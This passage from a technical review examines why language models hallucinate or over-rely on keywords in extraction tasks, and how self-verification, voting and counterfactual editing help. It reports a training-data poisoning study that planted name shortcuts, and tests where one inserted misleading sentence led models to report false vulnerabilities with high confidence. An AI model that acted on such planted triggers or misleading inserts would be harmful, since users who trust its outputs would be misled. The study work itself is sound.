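If a name appears in 1% of all outputs but in 20% of those whose prompts contain a certain phrase, the ratio is 20 and Ψ is about 3. In this account, a hallucination occurs when the associations that favour a wrong answer outweigh those that favour the right one. In one example, a model must name a successful singer born in New York whose name starts with "El". It answers "Elton John", who was not born there, instead of "Elvis Crespo". Adding "He never watched the Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely, although it should count against him because he wrote songs for the film.

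To find what triggers a particular hallucination, the researchers created 512 variants of each prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones, then searched for the subsequence most strongly associated with the wrong answer. To test it, they kept only that subsequence, which was half as long as the original prompt, filled the gaps with other text and checked whether the same wrong answer came back. It did in 46.5% of cases for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 42.5% for Olmo-7B, compared with 19.8% and 27.5% for the best rival method for finding influential tokens.

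Some of these figures may partly reflect answers that the models often give whatever the prompt contains. On one set of numerical questions, Llama repeated the wrong answer in 86.8% of cases, but it also did so in 54 to 58% of cases when the rival methods chose the tokens. In a more telling example, GPT-4o was asked to summarise a scientific paper from a link and described a different, very famous paper called "Adam". It named "Adam" again when the researchers kept fragments of the link, including the first digits of the paper's number, and replaced the rest of the prompt with random tokens.

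Olmo's training data is public, so the researchers could also check where the associations came from. They measured how often training documents that contain a trigger also contain the wrong answer. This frequency correlated at 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced the hallucination. Correct answers presumably depend on associations too, so the account does little to predict when a model will go wrong unless someone first measures the competing associations. The experiments covered tasks such as writing biographies, citing papers and importing software packages, but not extraction from a supplied text.

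### Common patterns that hide a rare condition

*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a special case in which a common condition in the prompt suppresses a rarer one. In an example from Zhang, Li and colleagues' *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), a model was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and answered "Kim Jong Un" because "North Korea" had overshadowed "singer".

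The researchers tested the idea by training models on artificial statements whose frequencies they controlled. The statements came in paired groups that shared most of their tokens but led to different answers, and one group in each pair was more common. After training, the researchers measured the relative hallucination rate, which is how often a model gave the common group's answer to prompts from the rare group, divided by how often it gave that answer to prompts from the common group, where it was correct. A model that gives the common answer to 90% of common prompts and 45% of rare ones has a rate of 50%.

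This rate rose with the logarithm of three quantities:

- how much more common the dominant group was, at ratios from 2:1 to 100:1;
- the length of the whole prompt relative to the part that distinguishes the rare group;
- the size of the model, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters.

In a logarithmic rise, each doubling adds the same amount. The curves from the artificial data also predicted hallucination rates after fine-tuning on tasks in ordinary language, with an average relative error of 8%.

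The effect of length could matter for extraction, where a short instruction, such as to return only the vulnerabilities used in the attack, accompanies a long report. ChatGPT did become worse at finding names when Han and colleagues surrounded the input with irrelevant passages. But Zhang, Li and colleagues measured length within short statements that the model had seen in training, so applying their law to new documents is a guess.

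The effect of size is even harder to apply to real models. The artificial training set had 19.6 million tokens, so the 13-billion-parameter model had more than 600 parameters for every token. Olmo-7B was trained on about 3 trillion tokens, or more than 400 tokens per parameter. The experiments on structured tasks also give little support to the finding that larger models hallucinate more in this way. Larger Llama models invented less evidence in the construction reports, and size made almost no difference when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed nouns. For the largest current models, Zhang, Li and colleagues offer only individual examples. For instance, GPT-4o gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive, but 50% when a longer description of the box surrounded the word "dead".

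Their attempt to reverse the effect provides better evidence that something in the prompt is being suppressed. The method computes the probability of each possible next token twice, with the full prompt X and with a version X′ that hides the overshadowed words, and ranks tokens by

log p(token | X) − log p(token | X′)

This method favours tokens that the hidden words make more likely. On questions about passages that conflict with what the model learned in training, it raised Llama-2-7B's share of exactly right answers from 8.5% to 26.8%. The model must therefore have encoded some of the overshadowed information, though it still got almost three quarters of the answers wrong.

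*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found in controlled experiments that misleading correlations in training data led to hallucinations, often with high confidence. Neither using larger models nor training models to refuse eliminated them. A filter that discards low-confidence answers would miss many of these errors.

### Looking inside the network

If a salient word decides a label, some part of the network must carry that word's influence to the output. These models process text in layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between tokens, and a small neural network then transforms each token's vector. Researchers can change one of these components while the model runs and see whether the answer changes.

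*Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind on GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Each prompt contained one demonstration per label, such as a film review followed by "Positive". The researchers stopped the label words from receiving information from the demonstrations. This often changed the model's answer when done in the first five layers, but had little effect when done in the last five or to other words. In later layers, the model tended to choose the label whose word received the most attention. The label words seem to collect information from the demonstrations, which the model then uses to label the new text.

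This could be how a model learns a planted shortcut from its demonstrations, but the experiment didn't include any shortcuts. The experiment's "label words" are also not keywords in the text to be classified. Wang, Li and colleagues tested only classification and no model above 6 billion parameters. Even without interference, the two models averaged only 52% and 57% accuracy.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, studied the effect of a keyword in the text itself. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and inserted one actor's name only into positive training reviews and another's only into negative ones. When 72 training reviews (about 0.3%) contained one of these names, accuracy fell by an average of 33 percentage points on test reviews containing the name associated with the opposite label. When 1% of the training reviews contained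 a name, the model got every such test review wrong.

The researchers located the cause with a technique called path patching:

1. They ran the model on a positive review containing the "negative" actor and recorded how strongly it favoured each label.
2. They replaced the actor with a random name and stored the output of every component.
3. They ran the original review again, substituting one stored output at a time, and noted which substitutions changed the preference most.

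A few attention heads in the last layers had the largest direct effect. They paid more attention to the actor's name than to a random name, and shifted the prediction towards one label. Eshuijs and colleagues call this a premature decision, because the label information comes from the name before the model has taken the whole review into account.

Switching off these heads cut the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on reviews with the original names by less than one point. The remaining loss was about 1 point for positive reviews and 11 for negative ones, so other parts of the network also contributed to the shortcut. This is strong causal evidence, but only for one type of keyword in one model from 2019. The researchers planted the shortcut during training, and they note that other kinds of shortcut may work differently.

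*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports similar evidence in more general open-weight models, for a shortcut that nobody planted. These models often complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Their internal scores usually favour "bird" less than when the sentence says "can fly", so part of the network responds to the negation, but another part outweighs it. Disabling some attention components largely restored the preference for the right answer, and the researchers traced the bias to the models' initial training. This resembles keyword overfocus, though the task is completing a sentence rather than labelling a text.

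Researchers have had less success finding a specific source of hallucination. *H-Neurons* (2025) reports that a small set of neurons, the individual units of a network, is associated with hallucinations. The same neurons promote over-compliance, such as accepting a false premise or following a harmful instruction. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that setting the activity of such neurons to zero in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters changed the hallucination rate by only 0.19 percentage points, a statistically insignificant difference. Both results can be right, since one concerns compliance and the other factual accuracy, but the activity of these neurons seems more likely to accompany hallucination than to cause it.

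### One failure or two?

A single error can be both a hallucination and a case of keyword overfocus, because the first term describes how an output relates to the text and the second describes why the model produced it. In the study by Liu and colleagues, for example, the gene name "Shh" led a model to label a passage "gene expression".

One possible shared cause is that the model accepts a strong cue without checking that the text supports the answer. This fits "Shh", "Elton John" and the bird that cannot fly. It also fits GPT-5.6 Luna's tendency to label celebrities with their real occupations when the text gives none. Luna never did this when the text gave a different occupation. Unsupported labels and overridden text might therefore have separate causes, but competing associations could also produce both results, because "plumber" in a text competes strongly with "actor", while a text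 about a choir offers hardly any competition.

Errors caused by required fields are harder to fit into this account. GPT-5.5 stopped fabricating reactions to social-media posts once the form had a truthful option. The posts were the same, so a stronger keyword cannot explain the difference. Invented medical codes also fit poorly, because they seem to occur when the model has no strong association between a phrase and the right code. Sun, Gai and colleagues themselves separate errors in which a wrong association dominates from those in which no association is strong, and they place shortcuts and overshadowing in the first group.

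A better account separates whether a model answers from which answer it gives. Forms, instructions and perhaps how past tests were scored affect whether it answers. Associations, including those from a salient keyword, affect which answer it gives. Both can contribute to the same error. When GPT-5.5 called a helpdesk customer "frustrated" without having a transcript, the required field made it answer, and the details of the ticket probably led it to choose that word.

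If this account is right, removing the details that suggest frustration should change which mood the model reports but not how often it reports one. Adding an escape value should reduce the number of unsupported answers, even when those details remain, but not change which mood the model reports when it does report one. None of the studies above tested these predictions, because none varied both the wording and the form on the same texts.

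## Does asking the model to check its own answer help?

Asking a model to check its own answers usually removes some wrong ones, but the gain is small, often under one point of F1 for names. The check helps most when the first answer lists far too much. It tends to miss errors that come from the text itself or from misunderstanding the task, because the model makes the same mistake again.

### How self-verification works

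Self-verification in *GPT-NER* has three steps:

1. The model marks all entities of one type in a sentence, such as locations.
2. For each marked entity, a new prompt repeats the sentence and asks whether the word is an entity of that type, yes or no.
3. If the answer is no, a program deletes the entity.

The second prompt can also include demonstrations. For example, the answer is "yes" for "Britain" in a sentence about two countries that backed a proposal, and "no" for "British" in a sentence about British mutton. A fine-tuned tagger selects the demonstrations from the training data by finding words with vectors similar to that of the word being checked.

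Wang and colleagues introduced the check because GPT-3 tended to label something even when a sentence contained nothing to label, with or without demonstrations. Their examples suggest that demonstrations can contribute to the problem. When GPT-3 marked "Hendrix" as a location, the only demonstration in the prompt contained a location, so the model had no example of a sentence without one.

Picking similar sentences as demonstrations can cause the opposite problem. For a sentence without entities, the search mostly finds other sentences without entities, and GPT-3 then has no example of how to mark an entity. After two such demonstrations, when asked to mark organisations in "Japan get lucky win", it inserted "Organization Entity" after "Japan". With two or four demonstrations, similar examples did worse than random ones. A yes-or-no question avoids both problems, because it requires no marking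 and its demonstrations can include both answers.

### When deleting answers raises F1

Suppose a text contains 80 entities, and a model returns 60 of them plus 40 wrong items. Its F1 is 2 × 60 / (100 + 80), or 0.667. The table shows what three checks would do.

| Check | Right items left | Wrong items left | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 0.667 |
| Deletes half the wrong items and 5% of the right ones | 57 | 20 | 0.726 |
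| Deletes half the wrong items and 25% of the right ones | 45 | 20 | 0.621 |
| Deletes every wrong item and no right ones | 60 | 0 | 0.857 |

Even a perfect check leaves F1 at 0.857, because a check that only deletes entities can't add the 20 that the model missed.

The threshold for adding a doubtful item also applies to deleting one. If a check deletes d items, of which c were right, F1 rises only if

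c/d < F1/2

Here F1/2 is one third. The 5% check deletes 23 items, of which 3 (13%) are right, so F1 rises. The 25% check deletes 35 items, of which 15 (43%) are right, so F1 falls. A check therefore has to be fairly accurate to be worth using, and it helps less when few of the original answers are wrong.

### The gains in 2023

On CoNLL 2003, the check raised GPT-3's F1 by 0.8 to 1.5 points, depending on how Wang and colleagues chose the demonstrations for the extraction step. The table also shows the number of wrong outputs per 1,000 names in the gold annotation, calculated from the precision and recall they reported.

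| Demonstrations for extraction | F1 before | F1 after | Wrong outputs before | Wrong outputs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.62 | 73.44 | 205 | 201 |
| Similar sentences | 84.36 | 85.90 | 206 | 171 |
| Sentences with similar words | 89.97 | 90.91 | 118 | 105 |

With random demonstrations, the check removed only about 2% of the wrong outputs. Better demonstrations for the extraction step helped far more, raising F1 by 17 points. On OntoNotes 5.0, the check raised the best F1 from 81.73 to 82.20. The check doesn't depend much on its own demonstrations, since it still raised the best CoNLL score to 90.62 without any.

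Deleting items can't raise recall, yet recall rose in all three settings in the table, for example from 91.4 to 92.06 in the last one. GPT-3 handled each type separately, so it may have given some names two types, and deleting the wrong type may have let the right one count. Wang and colleagues don't discuss this. The scores for GENIA, a set of biology texts, are also inconsistent. With similar sentences as demonstrations, the reported F1 rose slightly after the check, but the reported precision fell from 63.43 to 59.54, and the reported precision and recall imply that F1 fell.

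Sun and colleagues used the same kind of check on ChatGPT, as the last step after better demonstrations, voting and reasoning. It added 0.5 points of F1 on CoNLL 2003 (88.4 to 88.9) and 0.3 on OntoNotes 5.0 (81.6 to 81.9). On event extraction, it added 0.2 points for arguments and nothing for triggers. They also report significant gains for relation extraction, but the paper is missing the table of those scores. For RTE, a set of inference questions, the paper reports no change in one sentence and a gain of 6.4 points in the next.

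The check added 0.8 and 0.5 points on two sets of commonsense questions, at least as much as it added for names. Commonsense questions always have a right answer, so if the check worked mainly by removing labels from null instances, it would have helped more on tasks that have them. It seems to give ChatGPT a second attempt at any kind of question, which is useful, but the gains are little evidence about hallucination in particular.

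### Newer models and other texts

Two studies from 2026 repeated the *GPT-NER* check on very different material. In *AutoSpecNER*, Lee, Ventirozos and colleagues (2026) extracted 15 types of detail, such as the model, trim and battery capacity, from British car advertisements. The language model then checks whether each item is in the text, has the right type and has exact boundaries, and must answer "no" if any of these fails. In preliminary tests, F1 weighted by the frequency of each type rose from 0.375 to 0.409 for Mistral-7B and from 0.473 to 0.481 for LLaMA3-8B. They attribute this to higher precision with slightly lower recall.

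F1 improved much more for some rarer details. For LLaMA3-8B, it rose from 0.291 to 0.552 for battery capacity and from 0.112 to 0.213 for boot size. Most advertisements don't give these details, so asking for them creates many null instances, which would explain why the check had more answers to remove.

Deleting an item because of its boundaries can discard useful information, and the precision score won't show the loss. If a model returns "300 miles" where the gold annotation has "approximately 300 miles", the answer already counts as wrong, so deleting it improves precision, even though a car database would lose a usable value.

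Even with the check, the best language model in the main comparison reached an F1 of 0.778, compared with 0.901 for a fine-tuned encoder. The open models were also slower, each taking about an hour and a half to process 109 advertisements, while the encoders took a minute at most.

Wang (2026), in *Using an LLM to Tackle Difficult Cases in NER for Nepali Tweets*, tested Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters on 214 tweets that a fine-tuned encoder had found difficult. To check each item it had extracted, the model was given the tweet, the item and the definition of the entity type. Checking raised precision but lowered recall from 71.71 to 70.17, and F1 changed by only 0.03 points from 67.72.

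These figures imply that the check deleted about 18 items from a set of tweets with 390 names, and that about 6 of the 18 were right. At this level of F1, deleting items leaves the score unchanged if about a third of them are right, so the check made almost no difference. But more and better demonstrations had raised F1 by almost 10 points.

### A check with several parts

A more elaborate check did better on medical notes. In *VERGE*, Hooman, Nigam and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters decide whether each note recorded any of six symptoms of colorectal cancer or a family history of the disease. The model had to quote evidence for each "yes". A program then compared the quote with the note, and the model judged whether the quote supported that finding for that patient. If the quote failed either test, the model proposed a correction, and the cycle could repeat up to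 five times.

Precision rose from 0.764 to 0.849 and recall hardly changed (0.705 to 0.702), so F1 rose from 0.733 to 0.769. In total, the check corrected 98 labels and spoiled 35 that had been right. The effect depended on how often the first answer was wrong:

| Finding | Precision before | Precision after | Labels corrected | Labels spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectal pain | 0.47 | 0.65 | 43 | 8 |
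| Abdominal pain | 0.79 | 0.84 | 21 | 9 |
| Rectal bleeding | 0.80 | 0.94 | 20 | 1 |
| Weight loss | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1 | 3 |
| Constipation | 0.91 | 0.93 | 4 | 5 |
| Diarrhoea | 0.94 | 0.91 | 2 | 7 |

For the last three findings, where about nine in ten positive labels were already right, the check did more harm than good. A developer could therefore limit the check to labels that the model assigns too often. Hooman and colleagues compared development versions on the same notes they used for the final scores, so the gain might be smaller on new notes. A single clinician supplied the gold labels.

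The check flagged 367 labels, 222 of them because the evidence didn't support the finding and far fewer because the quote was missing from the note or matched it poorly. These are warnings, not confirmed errors, but they agree with the audits of extraction errors, which concluded that the model more often attached a real quote to the wrong finding than invented a quote. In one case, the model answered "yes" for abdominal pain and correctly quoted a passage about blood after a bowel movement, which is evidence of a different symptom. Of the 367 flagged labels, 226 ended up unchanged.

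### Checks that can add missing items

A second prompt can also have the model look for what its first answer left out. *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction* (Gero, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses four prompts in sequence, which have the model extract a list, look for omissions, find a quotation for each item, and delete items that their quotations don't support. In the paper's example, the search for omissions adds two diagnoses, an adrenal mass and liver fibrosis. The quotation for liver fibrosis shows that the doctors had ruled it out, so the last step deletes it.

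The table shows the effect of each step on medication names (GPT-3.5) and on diagnosis and procedure codes for hospital summaries (GPT-4). Both models are long out of date.

| Steps | Medication: precision / recall / F1 | Codes: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction only | 92.9 / 92.8 / 92.9 | 54.4 / 44.8 / 48.7 |
| With search for omissions | 88.1 / 94.6 / 91.3 | 55.3 / 50.1 / 51.7 |
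| With deletion | 94.9 / 91.6 / 93.2 | 55.7 / 45.1 / 50.4 |
| All steps | 94.2 / 92.8 / 93.5 | 55.8 / 49.8 / 53.3 |

In short texts about medication, the model's first pass had already found most items, so the search for missed items mainly added wrong ones that the final deletion step had to remove. In the much longer hospital summaries, the search found codes that the first pass had missed, and contributed more to the final gain than deletion did. Gero and colleagues ran the search at least five times on long texts, so part of the benefit may come simply from rereading the text.

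Missed items are hard to recover in other settings too. *VERGE* also searches the note whenever the model answers "no", but its recall did not rise. In a separate test, Hooman and colleagues used the model's token probabilities to select 571 uncertain "no" answers for rechecking. Only 53 were wrong. Rechecking corrected 5 of these and turned 35 correct answers into false positives.

### Confidence as a guide for human reviewers

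A developer can also keep all the answers and use a confidence measure to decide which ones a person should look at first. Qian tested three such measures on the threat reports from which models had extracted many background mentions: the confidence score from 0 to 100 that the model gave each item, agreement (the share of five repeated runs that returned the item), and the number of times the item appears in the report.

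For each measure, Qian took the 30% of answers with the highest values and compared their precision with that of all answers. The table shows the difference, which Qian had decided in advance should be at least 0.10 for a useful measure.

| Measure and model | Attacker groups | Vulnerabilities | Attack techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.179 | +0.118 | +0.153 |
| Agreement, GLM-5.3-Flash | +0.225 | +0.131 | +0.157 |
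| Stated confidence, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.042 | +0.063 | +0.066 |
| Stated confidence, GLM-5.3-Flash | +0.319 | +0.109 | +0.076 |
| Number of mentions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.367 | +0.084 | −0.034 |
| Number of mentions, GLM-5.3-Flash | +0.340 | +0.082 | −0.063 |

Agreement reached the mark in all six cases, but stated confidence did in only two. Stated confidence is of little use for ranking because more than 97% of the values lie between 80 and 100. The number of mentions worked best for attacker groups, presumably because a report repeatedly names the group it is about. It did not work for techniques because models often return a technique's standard name when the report uses other words.

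Even when a ranking is useful, most of the top-ranked answers can be wrong. Only 17 to 19% of the highest-ranked vulnerabilities were right, compared with 5 to 6% of all vulnerabilities. In the larger set of reports outside the test set, agreement raised precision for vulnerabilities by only about 0.06. When Qian simulated a review of attacker groups in order of agreement, 11 of the first 13 items were wrong.

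### One misleading sentence

Qian then tested whether high confidence means an answer is true. For each of 45 targets, Qian added one sentence in the original's style to a report and reran both low-cost models.

| Added sentence | Measured result | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly ties a vulnerability to the attack | Model includes it | 95.6% | 100% |
| Wrongly attributes the attack to another organisation | Model accepts the organisation | 73.3% | 95.6% |
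| Retracts the true vulnerability | Model drops it | 34.1% | 76.2% |
| Mentions a fake vulnerability but says it is unrelated | Model includes it anyway | 26.7% | 4.5% |

The models' stated confidence in the false vulnerabilities averaged 98.0 and 85.6, about the same as for the true ones. The false ones also appeared in 89% of the repeated runs. Agreement between runs shows only that the text consistently leads the model to the same answer, which can happen even when the text is wrong.

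The highest figures, 95.6% and 100%, are not clear evidence of a fault in the models. If a report states that the attackers used a certain vulnerability, a system that records what the report states should include it, as would a human reader with no other source. These answers are not hallucinations under the definition of hallucination as output that the text does not support. The last row is better evidence of a fault because the text there states that the vulnerability is unrelated. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still included it in about a quarter of cases, with an average stated confidence of 98.1.

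### Why a second look can repeat the error

Self-verification shows the model the same text again. If the first error was a slip, such as marking "Hendrix" as a location, a more direct question may well correct it. If the error came from a misleading sentence or a wrong idea of what counts as an item, the model will probably give the same answer again.

Suppose a model gets 40 items wrong, 20 through slips and 20 because of misleading text. If it rejects half of the slips and 5% of the other errors when it checks its answers, the check removes about 11 wrong items. It would have removed 20 if all 40 had been slips.

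In Qian's tests on the unaltered reports, self-verification worked much better for some models than others. The models had to answer whether each item belonged to the attack described in the report. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered yes for 93.3% of the right items, but also for 92.5% of the wrong ones that appeared in the report, so it apparently treated any item mentioned there as relevant. GLM-5.3-Flash answered yes for 87.1% of the right items and only 50.1% of the wrong ones.

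If those rates applied to all the attacker groups each model returned, deleting the rejected ones would raise F1 for GLM-5.3-Flash from 0.44 to about 0.55 and leave it almost unchanged for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Qian therefore recommends testing whether a verifier can tell relevant items from mere mentions before using it. Qian also writes that no verifier withstood the added sentences, but the detailed results for that test cover only stated confidence and agreement.

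#### Hiding the first answer

One way to make the check more independent is to hide the first answer from the model. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) found in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* that models tend to repeat a false statement that is still in the prompt. In their example, a model lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked for her birthplace in a separate prompt without the list, the model correctly answers Chicago.

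A Llama model with 65 billion parameters had to answer questions of this type from memory. When it answered the checking questions without seeing its draft, the average number of wrong names per answer fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and the number of right names fell from 0.59 to 0.38. When it planned and answered the checking questions in the same prompt as the draft, it still gave 0.98 wrong names per answer.

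The benefit may be smaller on other tasks. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that this kind of check caught 59% of wrong answers to reasoning problems, compared with 55% for a check with the answer in view. In extraction, hiding the draft also doesn't solve the larger problem that the model still has to read the misleading text.

#### Using another model

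Another option is to have a different model do the checking. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images and found that they were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves. This was probably because a model misread an image the same way when checking as it had when answering. It couldn't see that the answer was its own, since each check took place in a new conversation that didn't reveal which model had answered. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared 37 models on problem-solving tasks and likewise found low gains when a model checked itself or a model from the same family, because it accepted too many wrong answers.

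Neither study tested extraction, where using a different model to check the answers is only a partial solution. The second model may not tend to make the same errors as the first, but it reads the same report and could be misled by the same wording. Qian also tried a commercial verification model from another company, which helped only where its judgement of a short passage matched what the annotation required of the whole report.

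### Qian's repair experiments

Qian also tried to improve the first answer by changing the prompt or the form. The table shows the average change in F1 across reports, first for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and then for GLM-5.3-Flash.

| Change | Attacker groups | Vulnerabilities | Attack techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add three related passages from the same report | +0.032 / +0.083 | +0.007 / −0.002 | −0.051 / +0.036 |
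| Give up to five points of reasoning first | 0.000 / +0.125 | +0.001 / −0.014 | −0.112 / +0.064 |
| Return at most three items | +0.046 / +0.110 | +0.007 / +0.020 | −0.045 / +0.058 |
| Return only primary items | +0.111 / +0.167 | +0.015 / +0.013 | −0.065 / +0.066 |

Asking for primary items was the best fix for attacker groups, but none of the changes did much for vulnerabilities. Limiting the list to three raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's overall precision on vulnerabilities from 0.060 to 0.381, but the average F1 per report hardly moved, so the model apparently got no better at picking out the right one. The reasoning step that helped GLM-5.3-Flash made DeepSeek-V4-Flash clearly worse at techniques, so a developer can't assume that a fix for one model will work on another.

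### Checks that use other information

A check is more likely to catch a repeated error if it uses something that the first answer did not. In *MEVINCE* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a program has a list of the evidence that each attack technique requires, and it rejects a label if the model has not found that evidence in the report. This check is designed for errors like one in an earlier system, which concluded that malware had arrived as an email attachment although the report said nobody knew how it had arrived. The check reduced false positives, but the whole system's F1 was still only 0.310.

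If the source text is wrong, only outside information can reveal the error. In *AutoSpecNER*, a language model wrote an advertisement for an Audi RSQ8 but called the car an RS6. The annotation rules follow the text, so "RS6" is the right answer, and a perfect self-check would approve it. Finding the error requires comparing the text with the car's actual specifications, which the dataset includes for every advertisement.

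## What makes models depend less on keywords?

The remedies with the best evidence target a known shortcut. They either change the shortcut in the text before the model labels the text, or train the model on examples where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Broader methods, such as rewriting the whole text and voting, or listing keywords before reasoning, have raised accuracy, but nobody checked whether they made the models depend less on keywords. Training remedies can lower accuracy by a point or two on ordinary data, where the shortcut usually predicts the right label.

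### Paraphrasing and voting

To keep surface wording from dominating the label, Sun and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase a text several times, labelled each version, and kept the most common label. A misleading phrase should disappear from some versions. For example, "The news agency reports that" might become "According to journalists".

The method works only when the label applies to a whole text. In extraction, if "an officer" becomes "a member of the police", software can't easily map the answer back onto the input. Sun and colleagues therefore rule the method out for tasks such as finding names.

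Paraphrasing, the last remedy added, produced one more right answer per 500 texts on each of two datasets. Accuracy rose from 96.5% to 96.7% on CB, a set of inference questions, and from 98.2% to 98.4% on Yelp, a set of reviews. The Yelp figure assumes that the last row of the results is the paraphrase step, which the row's label doesn't mention.

Voting alone could explain gains of this size. An earlier step, which took a vote over ChatGPT's answers to several prompts with the original wording but different demonstrations, raised scores on CB from 93.8% to 95.2% and on Yelp from 97.5% to 97.8%. Sun and colleagues don't report labeling the unchanged text equally often and voting, which would be needed to isolate the effect of paraphrasing. They also don't report a test on texts in which a keyword suggests the wrong label.

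#### When a vote helps

Suppose a text contains a misleading word, and the model gets a paraphrase right only if the word is gone. If each of five paraphrases removes the word with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

With p = 0.6, the majority answer from five paraphrases is right 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single paraphrase. With p = 0.4, the majority answer is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than the 40% for a single paraphrase.

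The assumption of independence matters because some words are much harder to replace than others. Suppose a paraphrase removes a misleading word with probability 0.9 for half of these words and 0.3 for the other half, such as technical terms. The average is still 0.6, but the majority is right for 99% of the first group and 16% of the second. That is 58% overall, slightly worse than the 60% for a single paraphrase.

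Votes from language models are often far from independent. *Ask Me Anything* (2022) reports that different prompts for the same inputs gave highly correlated answers, which makes a simple majority vote less useful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote may have fallen short partly because weaker models counted equally.

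Voting also did little against a shortcut learned in training. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, trained a very small model on number problems with a planted shortcut. On problems where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, voting over five sampled answers raised accuracy only from 19.4% to 23.3%.

A paraphrase can also change the meaning. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025), one annotator judged that 95% of a model's paraphrases of questions kept the original intent, and another judged that 91% did. If those rates held for texts to be labelled, and errors were independent, all five paraphrases of a text would keep its meaning 62 to 77% of the time.

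### Changing only the shortcut

A more precise method is to edit only the shortcut. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) produce one version of the text for each possible value of the shortcut, have the model label every version, and average the probabilities.

One of their tasks is to decide whether a short biography describes an attorney or a paralegal. They fine-tuned models on data in which 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals were men, so gender became a shortcut. If a model learns such data perfectly, and gender and job details are otherwise unrelated, then

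odds of "paralegal" = odds from the job details × P(gender | paralegal) / P(gender | attorney)

The last ratio is 19 for a woman (0.95/0.05) and 1/19 for a man. Suppose the job details in a man's biography make "paralegal" 80% likely (odds of 4 to 1). The model's odds are then 4/19, so it gives "paralegal" only 17% and chooses "attorney". If the same biography describes a woman, the odds are 76 to 1, or 99%. Averaging the two probabilities gives 58%, which makes the label correct but less certain than the 80% that the job details support.

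Matton and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, any fixed weights rank the texts in the same order as the best possible predictor that ignores the shortcut. For the probabilities to be correct too, each version's weight must equal its gender's share of the training biographies with similar job details. In the example, those weights are 77% for the woman and 23% for the man, and the weighted average is exactly 80%. When the training data isn't available, the method can estimate the weights from the probability the model assigns to each version of the text. It uses equal weights instead if checks on unlabelled texts suggest that the estimates are unreliable.

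In the other task, the model judges whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and the shortcut is a closing sentence with the user's opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct". Matton and colleagues tested six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on data in which the shortcut usually pointed to the wrong label. The table gives the average AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random text from one class above a random text from the other. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value near 0 means the shortcut almost always misleads the model.

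| Task | No remedy | Edit and average | Fine-tuned on balanced data instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, fine-tuned with the shortcut | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Occupation, fine-tuned with the shortcut | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Maths, no fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.61 | – |
| Occupation, no fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.79 | – |

In the balanced data, the shortcut was equally common with both labels. Editing did about as well as retraining on this data when the fine-tuning covered all the text, but it did clearly worse on maths when the fine-tuning covered only the label (0.68 against 0.79).

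The models without fine-tuning followed the user's opinion on maths almost as strongly as the models trained to do so. It is debatable whether this is a fault, since a user's opinion can be evidence about a solution. The models without fine-tuning depended much less on gender, so the remedy had little to correct.

Editing discards a useful clue whenever the shortcut still predicts the label. In the biased occupation data, gender alone identifies 95% of the labels, so a model that uses it will do better on similar data than one that ignores it. Editing is worthwhile when the link between the shortcut and the label might change or when using the shortcut would be unfair.

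It also requires someone to know the shortcut and all its values. A simple rule can change an opinion sentence, but Matton and colleagues used Claude Opus to change the gender in biographies. A simpler variant removes the shortcut, much as name masking does, and labels only this neutral version of the text. In the fine-tuned occupation test, the neutral version scored 0.92, nearly as well as the average.

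### Listing keywords before reasoning

Clue-and-reasoning prompting leaves the text unchanged and has the model explain its evidence. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Text Classification via Large Language Models*, several of whom also worked on the ChatGPT paper, use a prompt with three steps:

1. List the clues in the text, such as keywords, phrases, tone and references.
2. Reason from the clues and the text.
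3. Choose the label.

One example is a film review that calls a screenplay "so clever you want to hate it". The clues include "clever" and "want to hate it". The reasoning step identifies the paradox and labels the review positive, despite the word "hate".

They tested a 2022 version of GPT-3 on two sets of film reviews and three sets of news stories. When the prompt included demonstrations, each came with clues and reasoning that GPT-3 had written after being given the correct label. The table shows the average accuracy over the five datasets.

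| Demonstrations | Label only | Reasoning, then label | Clues, reasoning, then label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 90.9% | 91.8% |
| 16 random examples | 91.3% | 92.8% | 95.0% |
| 16 similar examples | 94.1% | 94.4% | 96.0% |

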